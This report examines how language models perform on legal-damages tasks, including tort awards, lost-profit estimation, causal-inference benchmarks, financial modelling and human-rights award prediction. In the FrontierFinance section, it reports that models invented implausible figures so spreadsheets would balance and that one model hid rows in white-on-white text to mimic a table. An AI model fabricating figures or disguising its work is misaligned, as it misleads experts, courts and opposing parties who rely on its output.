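*LexChain* treats one court's decision as the correct answer, though another judge might reasonably have decided differently. This is a particular problem for shares of fault. No formula determines whether a driver is 60% or 70% responsible, so a model may lose marks for a reasonable answer of 60% if the court chose 70%. The total may also include a sum for distress, which is a matter of judgment too. The researchers did not have lawyers or judges answer the same questions, so we don't know what a good human score would be.

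The prompt may also leave out facts that the court used. A judge who awards 20,000 yuan for lost wages may have seen payslips and tax records, but the model sees only a summary and cannot recover missing evidence by reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 wrote those summaries from the full judgments and extracted the reference answers for damages and liability. A trained annotator reviewed them, but the summaries could still omit evidence or hint at the court's conclusion.

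*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) uses 24,406 Korean civil and administrative judgments and leaves out those in which the judge had discretion over the final order. This makes the correct answer clearer but probably also removes many disputes about how much somebody should pay. The researchers found that the "Facts" section of a judgment often omits indirect facts, from which a court infers the important ones, so they had a language model collect facts from the whole judgment. That reduces the risk of missing evidence but increases the risk of revealing the answer.

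The models tested in *LexChain* also date from 2024 and 2025. The low scores in *LexChain* are good evidence that GPT-4o was a poor guide to Chinese tort damages, but weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

### Newer legal benchmarks

*PLawBench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that newer models have improved. It tested 24 models on 850 questions about Chinese law, using marking schemes written by legal experts. Most of the questions ask for a case analysis, which earns separate marks for the conclusion, facts, reasoning and statutes. GPT-4o scored 41.7% on these analyses, GPT-5.2 scored 66.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 68%. Their scores for reasoning were 34.5%, 60.4% and 65.5% respectively. Newer models would do much better on *LexChain* if tort damages followed the same pattern, but this is unconfirmed because *PLawBench* covers many areas of law and has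 no separate score for causation or remedies.

Its lists of errors are more informative. When models advised members of the public, some failed to work out how the events were causally connected. In the case analyses, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 sometimes left out calculations needed for the conclusion, and Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 sometimes favoured one party's version of the facts. When drafting legal documents, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3.2 sometimes failed to check whether the amount claimed was justified. A model that makes this mistake would accept the pedestrian's claim for 100,000 yuan without checking whether she needed private nursing. The lists record whether a model made each kind of error, but not how often.

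*LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) also has no separate score for causation or damages. It divides its marks among legal accuracy, reasoning, completeness, clarity, following the task, and ethics and safety. However, each of its 12,337 marking criteria tests a single requirement, so researchers could pick out any criteria about intervening acts or the amount of a loss and score models on those alone, without writing new questions.

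### Judgments of reasonable conduct

A court decides whether somebody was negligent by asking whether they took reasonable care. It may also assign a larger share of fault to the person who was more careless.

Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, repeated an experiment by the legal scholar Christopher Jaeger with seven language models. Jaeger had people read about accidents and rate, on a 21-point scale, the negligence of someone who had not taken a precaution. The ratings were 4.98 points higher when 90% of people usually took the precaution than when only 10% did. They were only 1.1 points higher when the precaution was cheap enough to be worth taking than when it was too expensive, a difference that could have been due to chance. Legal textbooks give more weight to cost and treat common practice as evidence of what is reasonable, but not as conclusive evidence.

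Arbel had each of the seven models answer every question in a fresh session, so that it could not adjust its answer to match an earlier one. Across about 5,500 answers, the models also gave more weight to common practice than to cost. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro gave cost more weight in the main version of the experiment. Both factors affected the models more than people. Common practice changed the models' ratings by 9.71 points, about twice as much as it changed people's, and cost changed them by 4.41 points, about four times as much. A model could therefore agree with a jury about which of two people was more careless but give that person far too large a share of the blame.

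Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco's *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* compared 26 models with 500 people on 25 questions about quantities, such as how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. About half the people gave the amount they thought reasonable, and the rest gave the amount they thought ideal. The models' typical answers were often close to what people considered reasonable, but the models disagreed with one another much less than people did. Most models answered 24 hours to the landlord question.

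Some of the differences could matter in a tort case. The median person thought it reasonable for a car manufacturer to spend 15% of its profits on additional safety features, while the models' median answer was 5%. The models also gave a 30% chance that a company already found liable for pollution would pollute again, while people gave 50%. A model with these leanings might excuse a manufacturer that a jury would find negligent. But the questions gave no details of any particular company, so the answers can't show whether a model would still lean this way after being given evidence about a specific car.

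## Estimating lost profits

The plaintiffs in *LexChain* had already listed and priced their losses, and the court had to decide which losses to allow. A business that claims lost profits has a harder problem, because its main loss is money from sales it never made, and there are no invoices for those. An expert has to estimate what the business would have sold in the but-for world, and then how much of that would have been profit.

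Suppose a contractor bursts a water main and the flood shuts a café for six months. In the same six months of the previous year, the café had sales of $300,000. Its variable costs, which rise and fall with sales, such as ingredients and hourly wages, are 60% of sales. A comparable café across town stayed open, and its sales fell by 10% this year.

### Three ways to estimate the missing sales

The before-and-after method uses the claimant's own records from a period that the wrong did not affect. Here it gives $300,000. Using the same months of the previous year avoids comparing a summer with a winter, but the method still assumes that this year would have been like last year. If the café had been growing by 5% a year, a better estimate would be $315,000. If a rival was about to open next door, the estimate should be lower.

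The yardstick method compares the claimant with a similar business that the wrong did not affect. Experts often combine it with the before-and-after method by applying the other business's percentage change in sales to the claimant's past sales. The café's but-for sales would then be $300,000 × 0.9 = $270,000. Economists call this combination difference-in-differences. It depends on parallel trends, which *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) defines as the assumption that the two groups' average outcomes would have followed parallel paths without the treatment, which here is the flood.

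"Parallel" can mean that both cafés' sales would have changed by the same percentage or by the same number of dollars. Suppose the other café's sales fell from $500,000 to $450,000, and the claimant's sales started at $300,000. The claimant would have sold $270,000 if the percentages were equal, but $250,000 if the dollar amounts were equal, as the standard formula assumes.

The flood must also not have affected the other café's sales. If it blocked the road to both cafés, the 10% fall is part of the harm, and deducting it would reward the contractor for doing more damage. If some of the closed café's regulars went to the other one, its sales fell by less than local demand did. If local demand actually fell by 15%, for example, the claimant's but-for sales would be $255,000. Either way, the other café's accounts would show a 10% fall.

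The market share method multiplies the size of the market by the share the claimant would have held. Suppose the café had 10% of its district's café trade last year, and the district's other cafés sold $2.5 million during the closure. If all the café's customers went to those cafés, the $2.5 million is the whole market and the café's share is $250,000. If they all stayed at home, the $2.5 million is the other cafés' 90% of a market that would have totaled about $2.78 million, and the café's share is about $278,000. So even this simple-looking method depends on a counterfactual question about where people would have drunk their coffee had the café been open.

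No expert can account for every other influence on sales, and courts don't always require it. In a trademark dispute between two brewers, Stone Brewing's expert accounted for craft beer industry trends but left out some other possible reasons for the company's lost revenue. Fenwick's *Ninth Circuit Upholds Significant Trademark Damages Award* explains that the trial court treated the omissions as affecting how much weight the jury gave her evidence, and added that this was consistent with the jury awarding 25% of the damages Stone had requested.

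### The café's claim, step by step

The table builds up the café's claim one step at a time. It includes a loss after the reopening, because some regulars now go elsewhere. The owner expects to lose $20,000 in profit a year for three years.

| Step | Claim so far | What the new figure depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Count last year's sales as the loss | $300,000 | This year would have repeated last year, and sales are the right measure |
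| Deduct the 60% of costs saved | $120,000 | All the variable costs stopped during the closure |
| Allow for the 10% local fall | $108,000 | The café would have followed the comparable one |
| Add $20,000 a year for three years | $168,000 | The flood drove those customers away, and they would otherwise have stayed |
| Discount the future losses at 8% | $159,542 | The interest rate and the date of each loss |

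As with the bakery, claiming all the lost sales would ignore the costs that the closure saved. The amount saved depends partly on the facts. If hourly wages are 20% of sales and the owner kept paying the staff to avoid losing them, the café saved only its other variable costs, which are 40% of sales. The loss for the six months then rises from $108,000 to $162,000, provided the court accepts that keeping the staff was reasonable.

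Discounting converts a future sum into the amount that would grow into it if somebody invested it today. At 8%, $18,518.52 grows to $20,000 in one year. If the café suffers each loss at the end of a year, counted from the reopening, the three losses are worth:

20,000/1.08 + 20,000/1.08² + 20,000/1.08³ = 18,518.52 + 17,146.78 + 15,876.64 = $51,541.94

That is $51,542 to the nearest dollar, and adding it to $108,000 gives $159,542. If the losses fell at the start of each year instead, they would be worth $55,665. A rate of 7% would give $52,486. If the owner's $20,000 were lost sales rather than lost profit, the right figure would be $20,617.

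The discount rate matters much less here than the causal assumptions. Moving it by one percentage point changes the claim by less than $1,000, while a finding that the regulars would have left anyway removes all $51,542. The rate matters more over a longer period. *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) reports that an error of one percentage point can move the valuation of a large company by hundreds of millions of dollars.

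### The Sunday Ticket case

Human experts with the same records can disagree about the but-for world by billions of dollars. The National Football League's 32 teams pool their television rights, and the league sells them as a package. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States of America as Amicus Curiae* (2025) explains that fans can watch at most two or three Sunday-afternoon games free on local television. To see the other seven to ten, they had to buy Sunday Ticket, a bundle that cost about $250 a year in 2015 and was then available only from the satellite company DirecTV. Subscribers sued, arguing that the pooling was illegal and had raised the price. To measure their loss, they had to show what they would have paid without the pooling.

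The plaintiffs' two experts assumed different but-for worlds. Daniel Rascher, an economist at the University of San Francisco, used college football as a yardstick and estimated damages of $7.01 billion. John Zona modeled a market in which more than one distributor sold the games and estimated $3.48 billion. The jury adopted neither figure. ABC News' *Judge hears NFL's motion in 'Sunday Ticket' case* reports that the jury started with the 2021 list price of $293.96 and subtracted $102.74, the average price that home subscribers actually paid. The jury then multiplied the result, which it put at $191.26 (the correct difference is $191.22), by the number of subscribers. A smaller sum for bars and other businesses brought the total award to about $4.7 billion.

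The trial judge, Philip Gutierrez, said that the jury had relied on "inputs not tied to the record" (Michigan Public, 2024). According to the law firm Stinson, he found that the jury had calculated the average discount instead of the average overcharge, and he called the result "nonsensical". An overcharge is the price somebody paid minus the price they would have paid in the but-for world. A subscriber who paid $102.74 can't have been overcharged by $191.26, because the but-for price would then be −$88.52.

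The judge also excluded both experts' evidence after the trial and gave judgment for the league. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Amicus Brief*, he thought that Rascher's college football model was speculative and that Zona had not defined the "direct-to-consumer" product in his but-for world. On appeal, the subscribers' lawyer argued that a yardstick need only be reasonably similar in economic terms, and that the league itself had compared its telecasts with top-level college football.

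On October 30, 2026, the Ninth Circuit reversed the exclusions of expert evidence in *Ninth Inning Inc. v. National Football League, Inc.* According to the court staff's summary of the opinion, expert evidence is not unreliable merely because the other side can attack it. A judge may check whether the methods are reliable and the data sufficient, but the trial judge, Gutierrez, had gone further. The Ninth Circuit still upheld his order for a new trial on damages because the jury had not based its award on a proper consideration of the evidence.

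A new jury may therefore hear about two but-for worlds whose damages estimates differ by $3.53 billion. The earlier jury's $191.26 would be wrong in both. A benchmark that accepted only one expert's figure would mark the other expert wrong by a factor of about two. As in the copier dispute, a fair test would have to state which but-for world to assume.

### Choosing a method and carrying it out

The jury calculated correctly, apart from the four-cent error, but measured the wrong thing. Two 2026 benchmarks can detect the same kind of mistake in language models because they score the choice of method separately from the calculation.

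Sawarni and colleagues gave GPT-5.3, in reasoning mode, 174 questions about real datasets, 120 from political science papers and the rest from textbooks. The model had to name a research design and all its details, including which other factors to control for, and then write and run code to estimate the effect. It named the right general method for 81% of the questions but got every detail of the design right for only 37.9%. The median error of its estimates was 13.5%.

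The model did better on the 67 difference-in-differences questions, which are closest to the café's claim. It chose the right method 94% of the time and got the full design right 59.7% of the time, with a median error of 9.7%. An error of that size would change the café's $108,000 by about $10,500, and half of the model's errors were larger.

The 37.9% figure is a strict measure of the model's performance. On 28 questions, the model chose the right method but used the wrong technical name for the kind of average it was estimating. Another 24 errors came from one group of textbook questions about home visits to infants, in which the model mistook an observational study for a randomised trial, apparently because the question contained the word "assignment". The reference answers also allow only one design per question, though a competent researcher might defend another.

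Other errors would matter more in court. In 42 cases the model failed to control for something it should have. In one, it estimated the effect of parliamentary gender quotas on health spending without controlling for any of the five country characteristics in the reference design. An expert would make the same mistake by ignoring that the other café had cut its opening hours. In ten cases the model controlled for something it should not have, such as a factor that the treatment had changed. An expert would do this by adjusting for the café's online bookings this year, which were low because it was shut.

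A wrong design can still produce a nearly correct number. The model named the correct method least often, only 40% of the time, on questions that required it to adjust for known differences between groups. Yet its median error on those questions was 4%, the lowest of the four main designs. So a damages figure that looks about right is poor evidence that the reasoning behind it will hold up under cross-examination.

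*CausalVerify* (Zhang, Parra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an analysis that runs is also correct. Seven models wrote code to estimate an effect in each of 100 invented datasets. Of the 426 programs that ran without an error message, 15.5% gave a wrong estimate or none that the researchers could extract. The standard was very lenient. An estimate counted as correct if it was within 50% of the reference, so any figure from $54,000 to $162,000 would be accepted for the café's $108,000. With a tolerance of 10%, which the uncorrected $120,000 would narrowly fail, 27.2% of the programs that ran were wrong.

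When the code ran, Claude Sonnet's analyses passed 98% of the time at the 50% tolerance, and Kimi's passed 22.2%. The written explanations were little help in telling correct analyses from incorrect ones. A simple keyword check found that the text stated the true direction of the effect in 67.8% of the correct analyses and 60% of the incorrect ones.

In a second experiment, nine models read a description of a real study and committed to a design before seeing any data. They then wrote code for an artificial dataset with the same structure. The models, all available between March and August 2026, included GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4. They recovered both the estimate and its margin of uncertainty in 15% of runs. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the models' designs with the reference design and its technical conventions, the figure rose to 51.5%.

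Where the code ran both times, the success rate rose from 35.9% to 98.5%. This fits the finding about GPT-5.3 that choosing design details is harder for a model than calculating the result. It also suggests that most of the remaining failures were programs that did not run. A user would have the model fix these, but the experiment allowed only one attempt and limited answer length. The 15% therefore probably understates what the models could do in ordinary use.

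The improvement may also be overstated, because Claude models built the reference designs and the two Claude models in the test did best with them. The other models' success rate rose from 9.3% to 39.4% with the designs. On two further studies, where the researchers had fixed every convention in advance, only the Claude models improved.

Checking one model's figure against another's can miss an error that both share. In an early trial for the same project, models from two different companies both estimated an effect at 5.075 when the reference value was 1.428. They had made the same technical choice, and only a comparison with the reference revealed the error.

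### Building the financial model

An expert who has chosen a method still has to build a spreadsheet that the other side can inspect. *FrontierFinance*, released in April 2026, has 25 tasks of this kind, such as modelling a buyout or valuing a company from its expected cash flows. The language models had to find the company's published accounts, make assumptions and build the spreadsheet from scratch. Experts graded ten of the tasks. Human professionals averaged 77.2%, GPT-5.4 averaged 70.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 61.8%. The professionals averaged 18.3 hours per task, and the two models took less than an hour.

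GPT-5.4 beat the professionals on three of the ten tasks. Its low scores were a bigger problem than its average suggests, because a bad spreadsheet can take longer to repair than to replace. The graders judged that someone would have to start over on one of the ten human spreadsheets, two of GPT-5.4's and six of Opus 4.6's.

Estimating future lost profits requires discounting cash flows, the same technique used to value a company in two of the tasks. On those two tasks, the professionals scored 88.6% and 85%, GPT-5.4 scored 78.7% and 70.5%, and Opus 4.6 scored 58.7% and 61.1%. The gap between the professionals and the models was wider than on the tasks as a whole, but two tasks are too few to show much.

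The faults that Krumdick and colleagues describe would be serious in an expert report. Both models often entered fixed numbers where formulas should have been. If the café's spreadsheet contained only "51,542", a judge who preferred a rate of 6% could not change the rate and see the result. Both models also linked forecasts to the wrong periods. Some spreadsheets balanced only because the model had invented an implausible figure. One model hid about 88 rows in white text on a white background to imitate a table that the spreadsheet program could have produced itself. If an opposing expert found those rows, the report's author would be easy to challenge in cross-examination.

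The professionals' formulas worked, but some of their forecasts were crude. They held a cost at a fixed percentage of sales, or used a short historical average even though the figures had a clear trend. The café's claim makes the first assumption by putting variable costs at 60% of sales. A reviewer should therefore look for broken formulas in a language model's spreadsheet and crude assumptions in a person's, although models can make crude assumptions too.

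Human experts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the spreadsheets in *FrontierFinance*, and Claude consistently gave the models higher marks. Its marks correlated weakly with the experts' (0.20) when it had rough guidelines and more strongly (0.62) when it had a detailed marking scheme.

Older models were less accurate on longer calculations. *FinMaster* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini, among others, on the accounts of invented companies. Accuracy was over 90% on basic tasks but about 40% on complex, multi-step ones. It was 58% when the task required one financial measure and 37% when it required several. Newer models have overtaken all of these models, and have also overtaken GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6.

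### Arithmetic and compensation rules

Some experts have asked a chatbot to do calculations, as in the New York case *Matter of Weber*. In *The ORCA Benchmark*, Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues tested five chatbots that were freely available in October 2025 on 500 everyday calculations. Most of the researchers work for Omni Calculator, whose online calculators supplied the correct answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 63% right, Grok 4 62.8%, DeepSeek V3.2 52%, ChatGPT-5 49.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 45.2%. On the 43 questions about finance and economics, scores ranged from 41.9% for Claude to 76.7% for Gemini and Grok.

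Many of the answers marked wrong were nearly right, because an answer had to match the calculator's to the last digit displayed. One question asked for the balance after 18 months on a $50,000 deposit at 5%, compounded weekly. The correct answer is $53,892.27, and ChatGPT-5 gave $53,908.65. A $16 difference would not matter to a court estimating a café's profits. About two thirds of all the errors were slips in calculation and rounding, which running code should mostly prevent.

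In a more instructive example, a 35-year-old has $40,000 saved, adds $500 a month until retiring at 67, and earns 7% a year. The reference answer is $1,009,919.76, and Grok 4 gave $1,056,211.38. Herambourg and colleagues attribute the difference to a slip in calculating the growth of the $40,000, but that slip accounts for only about $48 of it. Grok's total exactly matches the result of adding each year's $6,000 at the start of the year, while the reference answer assumes it is added at the end. The question didn't specify the timing, and monthly payments don't exactly fit either assumption. The same choice changes the café's claim by about $4,100, so an expert has to state the timing rather than leave a chatbot to pick it.

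To assess a claim, a model may also have to know and apply statutory rules about compensation. *IPBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a test of American and Chinese intellectual property law, includes 316 questions on calculating compensation. DeepSeek-V3 got 66.1% of them right, GPT-4o 63.9%, Qwen2.5 72B 63% and GPT-4o mini 59.5%. GPT-4o scored 96% on the test's questions about legal concepts, so it more likely had trouble applying the rules than recognising the terms.

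These were multiple-choice questions with four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The format also helps a model that makes a small mistake, since it can choose the option closest to its result. *LexChain* offered no options, just as the café's owner would have none when estimating the loss, and its scores for total damages were much lower.

### Hindsight

A model's forecast can also have look-ahead bias, meaning that it uses information nobody had at the time. Suppose the flood happened on January 1, 2020, and an expert asks a model to forecast the café's sales for the next six months using only what people knew on that day. If the model was trained on later text, its forecast may be lower because that text describes the pandemic that closed cafés that spring.

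Whether this is an error depends on the legal question. If the court wants to know what a buyer would have paid for the café on the day of the flood, the estimate must exclude the pandemic, because no buyer knew about it. An estimate of what the café would actually have earned must include it, like the hurricane in the peeling paint example. Courts differ over how far an expert may use later events. If a model mixes the two approaches without mentioning it, the resulting figure measures neither amount.

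*Caution Ahead* (2023), a paper from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, reports significant look-ahead bias and poor numerical reasoning in commercial language models. The look-ahead bias may explain a considerable share of the models' apparent success at prediction in accounting and finance. The finding about numerical reasoning is probably out of date, but newer models will not necessarily have less look-ahead bias, and may have more if they retain more information about what happened to particular companies.

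Hindsight bias is most dangerous when the claim depends on whether an uncertain event would have happened. In the earlier example of the lost drug launch, suppose regulators later approved a rival's nearly identical drug. A model may then estimate the original drug's chance of approval at 90%, when an informed person at the time would have said 40%. It could support the higher figure using only trial results available then, so a reader could not detect the hindsight from the explanation.

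An expert can reduce the risk of hindsight by using a model whose training data ends before the date of the wrong, if one is good enough for the work. The expert can also remove the names and shift the dates in the documents, then ask for the forecast again. If the forecast changes although the accounts are the same, the model was probably using information from its training data. The check can fail because a model may identify a well-known company from its figures.

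Look-ahead bias can also inflate test scores. A test that has a model forecast past sales may only measure its recall of them. Krumdick and colleagues used recent financial information to limit this bias. Sawarni and colleagues drew on published papers and textbooks, so GPT-5.3's training data may have included some of the answers.

### A test of the whole claim

None of these tests covers a lost-profits claim from start to finish, and each supplies something that a damages expert would have to work out. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* gives the model a clean dataset and a precise question. The tasks in *FrontierFinance* come with detailed instructions, including some of the assumptions, and none involves a wrongful act or a but-for world. *ORCA* gives the model most of the numbers it needs. A model could do well on all three and still deduct the other café's 10% fall when the flood had caused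 that fall, or shift its estimate towards the $300,000 that the owner first claimed.

Multiplying the success rates wouldn't reliably estimate how often a model would get a whole claim right. The rates come from different models and were measured against different standards of correctness. A model that chooses a poor method for a claim may also be more likely to build a poor spreadsheet for it.

Researchers could build a fuller test from existing parts. Jiang and colleagues wrote a simulator that generates transactions and accounts for invented companies. A similar program could simulate the café twice, with the same customers, prices and costs but a flood in only one version. The difference in profit would be the true loss. Researchers would give the model only the records from the flooded version, the previous year's accounts and those of a neighbouring business. They could then mark each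 step in the café's claim separately.

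## Awards that follow no formula

A simulator could calculate the profits the café lost in the flood, but not how much to award the owner for distress. Suppose police unlawfully hold a woman in an overcrowded cell for ten days. Two judges could agree on every fact and on how badly she suffered, yet one might award €4,000 and the other €9,000 without either breaking a rule.

### How courts choose a figure

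Some courts publish tables of awards for pain and suffering. Chang, Eisenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Pain and Suffering Damages in Personal Injury Cases*, give the example of Japan, where most parties to traffic accidents settle because they can look up the likely award. Taiwan has no table or formula. Its judges usually copy out a standard list of factors, summarise the facts and state an amount.

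The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against European governments, publishes no scale either. *Non-pecuniary damages before the European Court of Human Rights* (Fikfak, 2020) reports that the court uses detailed internal tables but has refused to publish them. National courts in Europe usually use public scales, according to *Non-Pecuniary Damages for Human Rights Violations, 2003-2016* (Fikfak, 2021). The European Court also presumes that a violation caused distress and does not ask the victim to prove it, according to Altwicker-Hámori, Altwicker and Peters (2016).

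Awards can follow a pattern even when the rules behind them are unpublished. Altwicker-Hámori and colleagues analysed 929 awards, mostly from 2006. Other things being equal, awards were highest for harm to life or to physical or mental integrity, and higher in the older member states, where prices are generally higher. Fikfak studied 13 years of cases about killing, ill-treatment and unlawful detention. Once the court had found a violation, a victim's vulnerability or lasting injury made no significant difference to the award. Facts about the victim explained at most 5% of the variation. A language model that carefully assessed the harm to a prisoner's health would therefore be weighing something that hardly affected the court's awards.

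The sum claimed may also affect the award. Altwicker-Hámori and colleagues explain that the European Court of Human Rights starts from that sum and usually awards no more than it. One applicant claimed €400,000 and received €3,000, while another claimed €1 and received €1. But Fikfak found no correlation between the amounts claimed and the amounts awarded.

Other courts' awards follow the claim more closely. *What Is Stressful About Medical Liability?* (2026) examined cases of fatal medical negligence, in which courts awarded about 18% of the claim on average. Differences in the claims explained about 59% of the variation in awards. The paper's fitted line starts at about €24,000 and rises by just under €7,000 for every €100,000 claimed, so it would predict an award of about €58,000 on a claim for €500,000. More serious cases probably lead to both larger claims and larger awards, which would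 explain some of this link. But in Taiwan, Chang and colleagues still found a link between claims and awards after allowing for medical expenses, the level of injury and other measurable influences.

### How much people disagree

In *Diverging Decisions?* (Burd, Hans and colleagues, 2025), mock jurors read about a maid whose employer wrongly implied that she had stolen jewellery and repeated the allegation to another employer. The 176 jurors who found for her awarded between $0 and $1 million. The median award was $30,000, the mean about $72,000 and the standard deviation about $155,000. Changing the verdict form or the maid's name did not significantly affect the awards.

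This range may overstate disagreement about distress, because some jurors probably included the maid's lost earnings. They also decided alone, while real jurors discuss the case. In *Guiding Jurors’ Damage Award Decisions*, Hans, Reed and colleagues avoided the earnings problem by telling mock jurors that the defendants had already paid for all economic losses. In their first experiment, 197 students read about a school athlete with either a mild or a severe concussion. The students could tell the two injuries apart, and their geometric mean awards were about $19,000 for the mild concussion and $161,000 for the severe one.

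The students had more trouble agreeing on a dollar amount. With no guidance, their awards differed from the group mean by an average of about $576,000, after adjusting for the size of the award. The gap fell to about $381,000 when the athlete's lawyer suggested $25,000 for low, $250,000 for medium and $1 million for high levels of suffering. Agreement improved only in the severe case. The suggestions also raised the awards, so the students may have agreed more partly because they were following one side's figures.

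### A benchmark of human-rights awards

Earlier projects had tried to predict discretionary awards in American jury verdicts (2017), for mental suffering after fatal car accidents in Taiwan (2021) and in Brazilian airline passengers' claims (2023). In *Optimizing Numerical Estimation and Operational Efficiency in the Legal Domain*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 five Taiwanese awards for lost fingers and asked it to estimate five more. This was an illustration rather than a serious test, and one of the five injuries GPT-4 was asked about was already among the examples.

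*How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (Pu, Gonzalez-Salzberg and colleagues, September 2026) introduced a much larger test, ECtHR-NPD. It contains 14,575 Strasbourg judgments in which the court found at least one violation. It covers only non-pecuniary damages, whereas *LexChain*'s totals can combine distress with medical bills and wages. The system tested has to predict the total award in euros, which may be zero.

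Each system received either the full facts of the case or a short list of features, such as the number of applicants and the length of the violation. It also received the rights violated, details such as the country and year, and figures for the country's economy. Pu and colleagues hid the applicants' claims, the government's response to them, the court's reasoning about compensation and the final order.

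The researchers divided the cases by date so that the systems they trained could not learn from future cases. They trained these systems on 10,217 judgments up to July 2019 and adjusted them using 1,461 judgments from then until December 2021. The test used 2,897 later judgments, up to March 2026. The training data for GPT-5.4 and the other general-purpose models may have included some of the test judgments, but that would have improved their scores.

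The main measure is mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between predicted and actual awards. A few very large awards can dominate it. Suppose a system guesses €3,200 every time and the awards are €0, €5,000, €6,000 and €100,000. Its errors are €3,200, €1,800, €2,800 and €96,800. They average €26,150, and almost all of that comes from one case. The table therefore also shows the median error, which half of a system's errors exceed.

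| System | Mean absolute error | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess €0 | €11,713 | €3,400 |
| Always guess €3,200 (the median training award) | €11,006 | €3,200 |
| CatBoost (decision trees using listed features) | €9,881 | €2,315 |
| Median award in 20 similar earlier cases | €10,177 | €3,150 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, asked directly | €16,598 | €6,750 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, step by step | €10,782 | €4,500 |
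| Qwen3.5-Plus, asked directly | €16,400 | €5,000 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus, step by step | €19,080 | €6,500 |
| GPT-5.4, asked directly | €25,438 | €4,800 |
| GPT-5.4, step by step | €16,266 | €5,000 |

CatBoost, a statistical program that combines many small decision trees, had the lowest mean error, but was only 10.2% better than guessing €3,200 every time. Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model, did best of the prompted language models, but its advantage over the constant guess was small enough to be due to chance.

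Step-by-step prompting cut GPT-5.4's mean error by more than a third but left its median error almost unchanged, so it mainly reduced the largest errors. The same prompting made Qwen3.5-Plus less accurate. GPT-5.4 was no longer OpenAI's newest model when the benchmark appeared, so these results don't show how well the best models of late 2026 would do.

### Missed zeros and misjudged large awards

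The court awarded nothing in 953 of the test cases, about a third, but the language models rarely predicted a zero award. Pu and colleagues gave each system a score from 0 to 1 that combined the share of zero awards it identified with the share of its zero predictions that were right. Predicting zero every time would score 0.495. GPT-5.4 scored 0.006 when asked directly and 0.019 with step-by-step prompting.

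This was partly because the models lacked the necessary information. In 58.2% of zero awards across the whole benchmark, the court decided that its finding of a violation was sufficient. In another 36.1%, the applicant had not claimed non-pecuniary damages. Even perfect reasoning about the woman in the cell might not reveal that she had failed to make a claim.

Only 118 test cases, about 4%, had awards above €50,000, but they accounted for 52% of CatBoost's total error. CatBoost's average error on those cases was €125,816, compared with €102,854 for MiniMax-M2.7, a language model that could look up earlier cases and legal guidance. But when the correct award was zero, MiniMax was wrong by €21,977 on average, compared with €3,089 for CatBoost.

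The mean error also understates how useful a language model could be in an ordinary case. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-5.4 came within 50% of the actual award in 36% of cases, compared with 17% for CatBoost. CatBoost probably kept its estimates low because so many awards are zero. Low estimates limit the average error but are too low for many ordinary awards. A lawyer who already knows the court will award something might therefore learn more from GPT-5.4.

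### Multiplying by the number of applicants

Some of the worst errors occurred in cases with many applicants. In one, 195 applicants received €7,500 in all, and Qwen3.5-Plus predicted €1.5 million. In another, 90 applicants received €12,500, and the model predicted €450,000, or €5,000 each. Pu and colleagues attribute these errors to the model treating the award as a sum of individual payments. Their step-by-step prompt included an instruction not to multiply by the number of applicants, but their direct prompt did not.

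Multiplying one person's award by the number of applicants is sometimes right, however. Fikfak describes a case about conditions in a Greek prison in which the court awarded 47 prisoners €10,000 each, or €470,000 in total. But even when the court pays people individually, it tends to give each of them less if the group is larger. In cases about the right to life, each applicant received about €318 less for every additional person. A model therefore has to work out whether the court will award one joint sum or separate sums, which may not be clear from the facts.

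Even researchers can find it hard to tell whether the court awarded a sum to each victim or to all of them together. Altwicker-Hámori and colleagues sometimes had to consult press releases to find out. If ECtHR-NPD recorded an individual payment as the total, a model that correctly multiplied the payment by the number of victims would appear to have made a large error. Pu and colleagues checked that individual awards added up to the recorded total, but acknowledge that some errors may remain, especially in cases with several applicants.

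### Why sensible reasoning can produce the wrong scale

The step-by-step prompt asked a model to identify the relevant facts, consider a zero award, assess the harm, allow for the number of applicants and then choose an amount. A model could do the first four steps well and still have no rule for the last. Hans and colleagues' students had a similar difficulty. They could recognise a severe concussion but disagreed widely about how much money to award for it.

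The right scale for an award also depends on the court. Fikfak describes a 2013 case in which the UK Supreme Court cut an award for loss of liberty from £10,000 to £6,500 because English courts follow Strasbourg's lower awards in human-rights cases. A model that learned award sizes from ordinary English claims could describe a claimant's suffering accurately but predict too high an award in a human-rights case.

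Pu and colleagues suggest another cause, which is that training a language model on text does not penalise a wrong number according to how far it is from the right one. If the correct answer is €5,000, training does not necessarily penalise €500,000 more than €6,000, though the larger error is far worse for anyone relying on the figure.

With step-by-step prompting, Qwen3.5-Plus's predictions had a correlation of 0.53 with the actual awards, the highest of any system in the main comparison, but their mean error was nearly twice CatBoost's. Correlation ignores scale, so a model that predicted exactly ten times every award would score a perfect 1. Besides getting the scale wrong, Qwen3.5-Plus was worse than CatBoost at ranking the cases by award size.

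Showing a model earlier awards did not reliably correct the size of its own. GPT-5.4's mean error rose from €16,266 to €22,051 when the step-by-step prompt included up to five similar cases with their awards and the court's reasoning. Taking the median award from 20 similar cases gave an error of €10,177. The examples in each prompt included at most one zero award, which may have made GPT-5.4 more likely to predict a payment.

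### Adding the claims and the court's reasoning

In a separate diagnostic run, Pu and colleagues gave two language models some of the hidden material, including the applicants' claims and the court's reasoning about compensation, but not the final amount. Both models could also look up earlier cases and legal guidance. Qwen3.5-Plus's mean error fell from €18,220 to €8,810, and MiniMax's from €16,571 to €8,819. Both then identified zero awards almost perfectly.

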